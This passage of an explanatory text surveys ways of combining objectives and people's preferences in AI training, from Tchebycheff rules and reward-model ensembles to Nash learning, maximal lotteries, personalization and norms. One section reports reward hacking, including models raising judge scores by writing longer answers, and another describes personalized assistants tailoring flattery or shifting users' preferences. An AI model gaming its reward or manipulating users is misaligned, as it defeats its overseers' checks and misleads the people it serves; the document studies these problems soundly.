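They tested the rule in four small simulated worlds that gave separate scores for performance and safety. In one, a robot had to deliver two bottles and might drop and break one on the way. They compared several curves with a method that first brings safety up to a threshold. All the methods eventually learned the tasks about equally well, so the comparison concerns mistakes made during learning. With breakable bottles, the rule averaged 5.57 points and the threshold method 2.55. When the team multiplied the safety scores by 100, the rule averaged −4.33 and the threshold method −0.21.

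The reversal reflects the general problem that curves depend on units. If the company scored everything out of 1 instead of 10, Fast would win under this rule with a total of 1.34, against 1.01 for Balanced and 0.97 for Guarded.

### Distance from an ideal point

The company could also list the best available score on each objective and choose the policy that comes closest to the whole list. The usual version, named after the mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev and often spelled Tchebycheff, minimizes the largest weighted shortfall:

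largest of w₁(z₁ − x₁), w₂(z₂ − x₂), …, wₖ(zₖ − xₖ)

where zᵢ is the ideal score on objective i. For the three policies, the ideal is (10, 9, 10). Fast falls short by 10 on privacy and Guarded by 9 on usefulness, but Balanced never falls short by more than 6. *Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) explains that this rule and the weighted sum are the two ends of one family. Adding up the shortfalls instead of taking the largest gives totals of 10, 17 and 16, and the same ranking as the plain sum.

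The rule can reach compromises in a dent, but the developer still needs the right weights. Doubling the weight on privacy changes the largest shortfalls to 20, 12 and 9, so the rule picks Guarded. *GaussianPSL* (2025) notes that each Pareto-optimal solution can be reached with some set of weights, but nobody knows in advance which set.

The result also depends on the ideal. If a rival's assistant scores 15 on usefulness and the company adopts that score as its ideal, the largest shortfalls become 10 for Fast, 11 for Balanced and 14 for Guarded. Fast now wins, although none of the policies has changed. In reinforcement learning, the best achievable scores are usually unknown. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) therefore uses an estimate that changes during training.

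Training on only the largest shortfall can be unstable, because the direction of improvement changes abruptly when a different objective becomes the worst. A smoothed version replaces the maximum with

μ × ln(e^(s₁/μ) + e^(s₂/μ) + … + e^(sₖ/μ))

where sᵢ is the weighted shortfall on objective i and μ controls the smoothing. With μ at 1, Balanced's shortfalls of 6, 5 and 6 receive about 42%, 16% and 42% of the training signal, so no objective drops out. This version proved the most robust in GraphAllocBench's tests on fronts with deep dents. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, adjust the smoothing as they train robots, using more when the objectives conflict and less when they align.

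Such a rule can be useful for reasons other than dents. *Harmony Harness* (2026) searches for better harnesses, the software that lets a language model act as an agent. In the last round of one search, a single harness was best on both objectives, so no trade-off remained. The rule still helped guide the search because it rejected any new harness that improved one objective by giving up the other.

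### How often bad answers still reach the top

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FACES*, compared several of these rules on the same answers. They were training a chatbot to give emotional support based on a conversation and images of the user. It had to interpret the images, recognize the emotion, understand the situation, choose a strategy and write a helpful reply, and each answer received five scores from 0 to 1. A plain average would let a good understanding of the user make up for a useless reply. The team's gated rule instead calculates

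average of the three understanding scores × strategy score × outcome score

They multiplied only some of the scores because multiplying all five can make training too sensitive to noise.

For the comparison, the chatbot wrote five answers to each of 369 prompts. After removing badly formatted ones, the team ranked the remaining 1,829 answers by each rule and looked at the top 457 in each ranking. An answer counted as a critical failure if its strategy or outcome score was in the bottom quarter of all the answers.

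| Rule | Critical failures near the top | Average strategy score | Average outcome score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear sum | 2.4% | 0.325 | 0.328 |
| Geometric mean | 0.0% | 0.313 | 0.317 |
| Tchebycheff (here, the minimum) | 0.0% | 0.314 | 0.311 |
| Gated | 0.0% | 0.343 | 0.346 |

The linear sum let through 11 critical failures, and the other rules let through none. This difference is partly built into the test, because the team defined failures by low scores on two qualities, and the other rules penalize low scores heavily. On average, the linear sum's top answers scored slightly higher on strategy and outcome than those chosen by the geometric mean or the minimum.

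The gated rule was less effective when comparing answers within groups that shared a prompt, as happens in training. A critical failure received the largest advantage in 14.9% of groups under the linear sum and 11.1% under the gated rule. Even when all five answers in a group are poor, one of them still ranks first. Ren and colleagues also trained the chatbot without the gate, and five of six automatic measures of its answers got worse, though mostly by small amounts.

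### Several rewards for the same goal

These rules can also protect against errors in the reward itself. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggested giving a system several rewards for the same goal, because it would be harder to exploit flaws in all of them at once. Developers could combine the rewards by taking their average, their minimum or a quantile, such as the score that a quarter of them fall below. Here the columns all measure the same thing, so a difference between them is an error, not a conflict of interests. If three reward models score an answer 9, 9 and 1, the average is 6.3, but the minimum is 1, so taking the minimum treats the one low score as a warning.

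Amodei and colleagues themselves stated the main limit, which is that some bad behavior may affect all the rewards "in a correlated manner". For example, suppose each model's error has a standard deviation of 1 point. Averaging five models reduces this to 0.45 if their errors are independent, but only to 0.77 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. With that correlation, averaging a hundred models reduces it only to 0.71.

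Later tests confirmed the concern. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because the members made similar mistakes. Ensembles worked better when their members had been pretrained separately (pretraining is the first and longest stage of training) than when they differed only in the final stage. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proved that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the resulting policy approaches the best policy under the biased average.

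*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) distinguishes harmless shared errors from dangerous ones. When all judges rate every answer to a prompt one point too high, the best answer still scores highest. But if every judge overrates long answers, a model can raise its score by writing more, and using the average or minimum of the judges' scores won't prevent this.

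## Keeping disagreement instead of producing one reward

A floor or a product changes which policy wins, but Una, Sam and Pia all still get the same assistant. Fast, the winner under a plain sum, gives them a total of 19 points. If Una and Sam used Fast and Pia used Guarded, the total would be 29, and all three would have their favorite. A single reward can't produce this result, because it gives an answer the same score no matter who is asking.

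A single score also hides disagreement, and training can make this worse. Halpern and colleagues describe "preference collapse", in which a model concentrates on a few high-scoring answers even when the reward supports a wider range.

Developers can avoid a single reward by training directly on comparisons, keeping many reward functions, combining people's rankings of whole policies, or giving different users different policies.

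### A game between two proposals

Christiano's comparison C(a, a′), which measures how much better action a is than action a′, can train a system without scoring each action separately. Two agents propose actions a and a′. The first receives C(a, a′) and the second receives C(a′, a), so each does well by proposing an action the overseer prefers to the other's. Christiano's Arbital essay *Optimizing with comparisons* notes that one learning system can act as both agents.

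If the overseer's comparisons come from a consistent score V, so that C(a, a′) = V(a) − V(a′), the best strategy is to maximize V. The game matters when the comparisons form cycles, so that every action loses to some other action. The solution is then an equilibrium, usually a mixture of actions, in which neither agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. Christiano thought this was the only solution that could be sensible for such comparisons, and that it would be fine for most of the uses he had in mind, even if the overseer reported only which action was better. His reason was that no alternative reliably outperforms an action in the mixture, because there is always some plausible third proposal against which the alternative does worse than that action.

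Social choice theorists had already found the same solution for elections. A maximal lottery gives each option a probability, chosen so that the lottery at least breaks even against any rival lottery in an average majority vote. Suppose 40% of people rank three answers A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25% rank them C, A, B. A then beats B by 30 percentage points, B beats C by 50, and C beats A by 20. If the lottery gives the answers probabilities p, q and r, each answer has to break even against it:

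- A: 30q − 20r = 0
- B: 50r − 30p = 0
- C: 20p − 50q = 0

The solution is a lottery that chooses A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. A reward model trained on the same people's preferences would give B the highest score, because B wins the most comparisons on average, but the lottery chooses B least often.

The probabilities don't match the sizes of the groups. The 25% who like C best get it 30% of the time, while the 35% who like B best get it 20% of the time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes aligning the policy in proportion to the population instead.

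A lottery also preserves disagreement only when no option beats all the others. As *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a cycle like this one requires every group to be smaller than half. If the first group grew to 51%, A would win every contest and the lottery would always choose it. The company's lottery would always choose Fast because Una and Sam prefer it, and Pia would never get any privacy.

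### Nash learning

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, turned this idea into a way of training language models. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for the policy π that maximizes

the lowest value of P(π beats π′) over all rival policies π′

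where P is the probability that a person prefers an answer from π to one from π′. In practice, the model writes an answer, an opponent writes another, and the preference model's verdict becomes the reward. In one version, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the model before training, so the developers don't have to store a series of past opponents.

The preference model takes both answers as input, so its estimate doesn't depend much on which other answers were in the data. In the earlier example where X beat both Y and Z by 55% to 45%, Nash learning would choose X however often Z appeared.

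*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that Nash learning approximates a maximal lottery and tests this on a small model, Gemma 2 2B, with 2,048 simulated comparisons of three colors. When the preferences formed an evenly balanced cycle, a method from the same family as Nash learning named each color about a third of the time, while ordinary RLHF settled on one color. When three of five people liked blue best, that method chose blue whether or not green was an option, but RLHF switched from blue to red when green was added. The test used one-word answers, so it doesn't show how often the methods would differ in ordinary conversations.

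Nash learning also achieves the best possible bound on distortion, the worst-case loss of average utility. Halpern and colleagues add that this guarantee holds even when training penalizes drift from the original model, as long as the learned policy is compared only with policies that drift no further. A majority's slight preference may still outweigh a minority's intense one.

The practical gain may be modest. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) applied several rules for choosing an answer to samples of 64 answers. In 73.8% of the samples, the answer with the highest Borda score also beat every other answer, so the Nash and Borda rules agreed. Choosing answers by the Nash rule gave a win rate 4.0% higher than choosing them with a reward model.

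*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that in Nash learning, the judge's accuracy limits how good the model can become, and the training signal weakens when both answers are good. Near-copies also remain a problem. Halpern and colleagues note that an exact duplicate leaves a maximal lottery unchanged, but an approximate one can change it, however close it is.

Asking for several answers doesn't help Pia either, since a policy that always uses Fast will produce several Fast answers. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proves that drawing more answers from a Nash policy does not meet its standard of "universal alignment". Even when the lottery varies its answers, it doesn't match them to people. This may be harmless for a novel recommendation, but not for the dose of a medicine.

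### Many reward functions

Developers can instead keep a collection of reward functions, each with a share of the total weight. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, require the collection to be pairwise calibrated, meaning that for any two answers to a prompt, the combined weight share of the reward functions that score the first higher must match the share of annotators who prefer it.

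In the earlier example, 55% of people ranked the answers X, Y, Z and 45% ranked them Y, Z, X. The single fitted reward predicted that 37% would prefer X to Y, when 55% did. Two reward functions, one for each ranking, with weights of 55% and 45%, reproduce every percentage exactly. Three reward functions can reproduce a cycle in majority preferences in the same way, because each function represents one consistent ranking.

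The method doesn't require developers to know who made each choice or to sort people into groups. Shapira and colleagues report that a small collection of reward functions can be approximately calibrated. They also report that the functions the method learned were meaningfully different and matched people's choices better than a single reward did.

But pairwise percentages don't determine how people rank all the answers. Suppose half of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every comparison splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them A, C, B and half rank them B, C, A. Everyone's second choice is B in the first population and C in the second, so a perfectly calibrated collection could still lead to the wrong compromise.

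Rare preferences are also easy to lose. Shapira and colleagues show that developers can remove extreme outliers while keeping the collection calibrated. Removing reward functions that together hold 1% of the weight changes each predicted share by at most one percentage point. That is reassuring if the outliers are errors, but they could also represent the students who need to hear about the Pell Grant.

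The system still has to answer each user. It could pick a reward function at random, but in the example with X and Y, only 50.5% of users would then get their favorite (0.55² + 0.45²), compared with 55% if it always gave X. Random choice preserves variety across the population but doesn't ensure that each user gets what they want. Halpern and colleagues list other uses for such a collection, including showing several answers side by side, writing a consensus statement, and choosing the function that best fits what a user has said. Side-by-side answers let users choose, but they take longer to read and don't help a system that has to act.

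### Ranking policies by volume

A voting rule could combine people's rankings of whole policies, but there are usually infinitely many policies to rank. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, in *Policy Aggregation*, rank policies by volume instead. They describe a policy by how often it leads the system to take each action in each situation. The achievable combinations of these frequencies form a solid with flat faces, called the occupancy polytope. A person's expected reward rises steadily in one direction across this solid, so a flat cut through a policy, perpendicular to that direction, separates the policies that person likes more from those they like less. The share of the volume on the less-liked side serves as the policy's rank for that person.

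If the company can mix its three policies in any proportions, the solid is a triangle with one policy at each corner. These are the shares of the triangle that each person likes less than a given policy:

| Policy | Una | Sam | Pia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Balanced | 33% | 29% | 40% |
| Guarded | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Even mix of Fast and Guarded | 63% | 65% | 58% |

Doubling Pia's scores changes none of these figures, because it doesn't move the cuts. The company can now apply rules that normally require a list of options. Alamdari and colleagues mention approval voting, the Borda count, quantile fairness and the proportional veto core. A rule that maximizes the lowest percentage would pick a mix with slightly less than half Fast, which gives everyone at least 60%. Under a veto rule, each group can block a volume of policies proportional to its size, so Pia could block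 Fast by herself.

This method avoids comparing the strength of people's preferences, but its result depends on how engineers describe the system. If Fast and Guarded are the only actions, an even split between them ranks above 50% of the mixtures for everyone. If the engineers list an identical copy of Fast as a third action, the same split ranks above 25% of the mixtures for Una and 75% for Pia, although the assistant can't do anything new. The method also needs a reward function for each person and still produces one policy for everyone.

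### A set of policies to choose from

If the company doesn't know which rule it will want, it can train several policies and choose later. Shapira and colleagues describe building a small portfolio that contains a nearly optimal policy for each of a wide range of aggregation rules. For the power mean, the company needs only Fast and Balanced, because at every p up to 1, one of these two is the best of the three policies. The company can therefore decide later how strongly to protect the lowest score.

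Different people can also use different policies. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots with two teachers who wanted different things, such as a fast run and a slow, energy-saving one. They learned a separate reward model from each teacher's comparisons, trained six policies with different weights on the two rewards, and let each teacher use whichever policy served them best. Robots trained on the pooled comparisons or on the average of the two rewards made little progress.

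The evaluation favored LEMUR because each teacher could choose from six LEMUR policies but got only one policy from each of the other two methods. A fairer comparison is with an earlier method that also trained six policies but learned from pooled comparisons. On a measure of how good and varied the available trade-offs were, LEMUR was clearly better in one of four tasks and about equal in the others. Most of the teachers were computer programs. In the one test with human feedback, the researchers acted as the teachers and made 200 comparisons each. LEMUR's main version also uses weighted sums to train its policies, so Balanced would not be among them.

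### A different assistant for each user

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) goes further and argues that models should adapt to each person. A few thousand annotators currently shape models that billions of people use. If 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications, training favors directness, and the 40% needlessly get a worse assistant. Gârbacea calls this result "preference mediocrity" and compares it to making shoes in one size.

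Developers can personalize a model without training a separate one for each user. They can put the user's stated preferences in the prompt, add a small set of adjustable parameters to a shared model, or represent each user as a mixture of a few common reward functions and estimate the mixture from a handful of choices. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% over models without personalization on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized language tasks. These gains show that models can learn individual habits, but they don't measure whether people are better off after months of use.

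A system that learns what pleases a particular user can tailor its flattery to that user, which could make sycophancy like that of the GPT-4o update harder to notice. It could also confirm the user's existing opinions, or gradually shift the user's preferences to suit the company. Gârbacea replies that training everyone's assistant on majority preferences also influences people, by making their views more alike, and cites a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on contested questions. This is a fair criticism of giving everyone the same assistant, but it doesn't make personalized manipulation less harmful. Proposed safeguards include letting users inspect and correct their profiles and making sure they encounter opposing views.

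Personalization can also harm third parties. Suppose Pia sends Una an email about her health. If Una's assistant is Fast, it may expose the email, even though Pia chose Guarded for herself. The total of 29 is correct only if each person's assistant affects nobody else. Gârbacea therefore limits personalization. Tone, format and level of detail can vary freely, but sensitive or value-laden topics need safeguards, and factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection from harm must be the same for everyone.

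Someone has to draw these lines for all users at once, which brings back the problem of combining preferences. Gârbacea suggests settling it through open deliberation and a process people can contest. Other decisions have to be shared, since a reservoir has only one water level and a donor heart can go to only one patient. Even a fully personal assistant has to trade one user's objectives against each other, and a weighted sum of them can still miss a compromise that lies in a dent in the Pareto frontier. Personalization works best in matters such as style that mostly affect the user alone, which is also where Gârbacea's case is strongest.

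### Norms in place of preferences

Tan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow norms suited to their roles instead of combined preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate those norms. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and an assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits when it is unsure what someone wants, helps people think through hard choices without pretending to know the best option, and may refuse to harm others.

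Tan and colleagues point out that much of RLHF already works this way. Labelers who judge whether an answer is harmless are applying a standard, not reporting what they would enjoy. Confusing the two can lead to bad decisions. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Averaging the answers may correctly measure enjoyment, but it doesn't settle whether the model should write the stories. Tan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto.

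They also expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a scale for comparing everyone's preferences. Una, Sam and Pia could all accept a rule that the assistant must ask before sharing personal data, without agreeing on how many points of speed a point of privacy is worth. When people can't agree, Tan and colleagues propose using norms that people would hypothetically accept, or letting each party run its own system if that does little harm to others. They concede that disagreement is more dangerous when the harm is substantial, and hope people will at least negotiate minimum safety standards. It is also difficult to work out what people would hypothetically accept, and a developer could easily mistake its own views for theirs.

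Negotiation can also produce bad norms. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also rejects preference matching, but warns that if some parties hold unacceptable values, negotiation may endorse them. The paper proposes first setting an objective minimum standard that nobody can negotiate away, even though this rules out many preferences people have. People would still disagree about what belongs in that minimum.

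### Whether every choice implies weights

A defender of aggregation can reply that choosing how a system acts always involves weighing people's interests in some way, so it is better to do so openly. For example, a company that releases Fast has in effect given privacy a weight of at most 1.6.

This is false as a claim about weighted sums. If a company releases Balanced, no non-negative weights can explain its choice. A system that follows norms may also make choices that no single set of weights fits. Suppose a rule about consent makes the assistant give up 3 points of speed to protect 1 point of privacy. When the user has consented, the assistant gives up 1 point of privacy to gain 1 point of speed. The first choice implies that privacy's weight is at least 3 times speed's, and the second implies that it is no greater than speed's.

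The defender can answer that this is wasteful, because reversing both choices would leave total privacy unchanged and add 2 points of speed. This objection is strong if both cases affect the same person and the scores include everything that person cares about. It is much weaker if one person loses the privacy and another gains the speed, or if consent matters in itself and the scores leave it out.

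The reply is more convincing as a claim about the people who write the norms. A car can obey a speed limit without weighing anything, but whoever set the limit weighed lives against travel time. Tan and colleagues can accept this and still prefer negotiation, because they object to letting a small group decide how much everyone's preferences count. But negotiation has the same weakness if some parties have much more bargaining power than others, so Tan and colleagues require either a fair starting position or terms that no one could reasonably reject.
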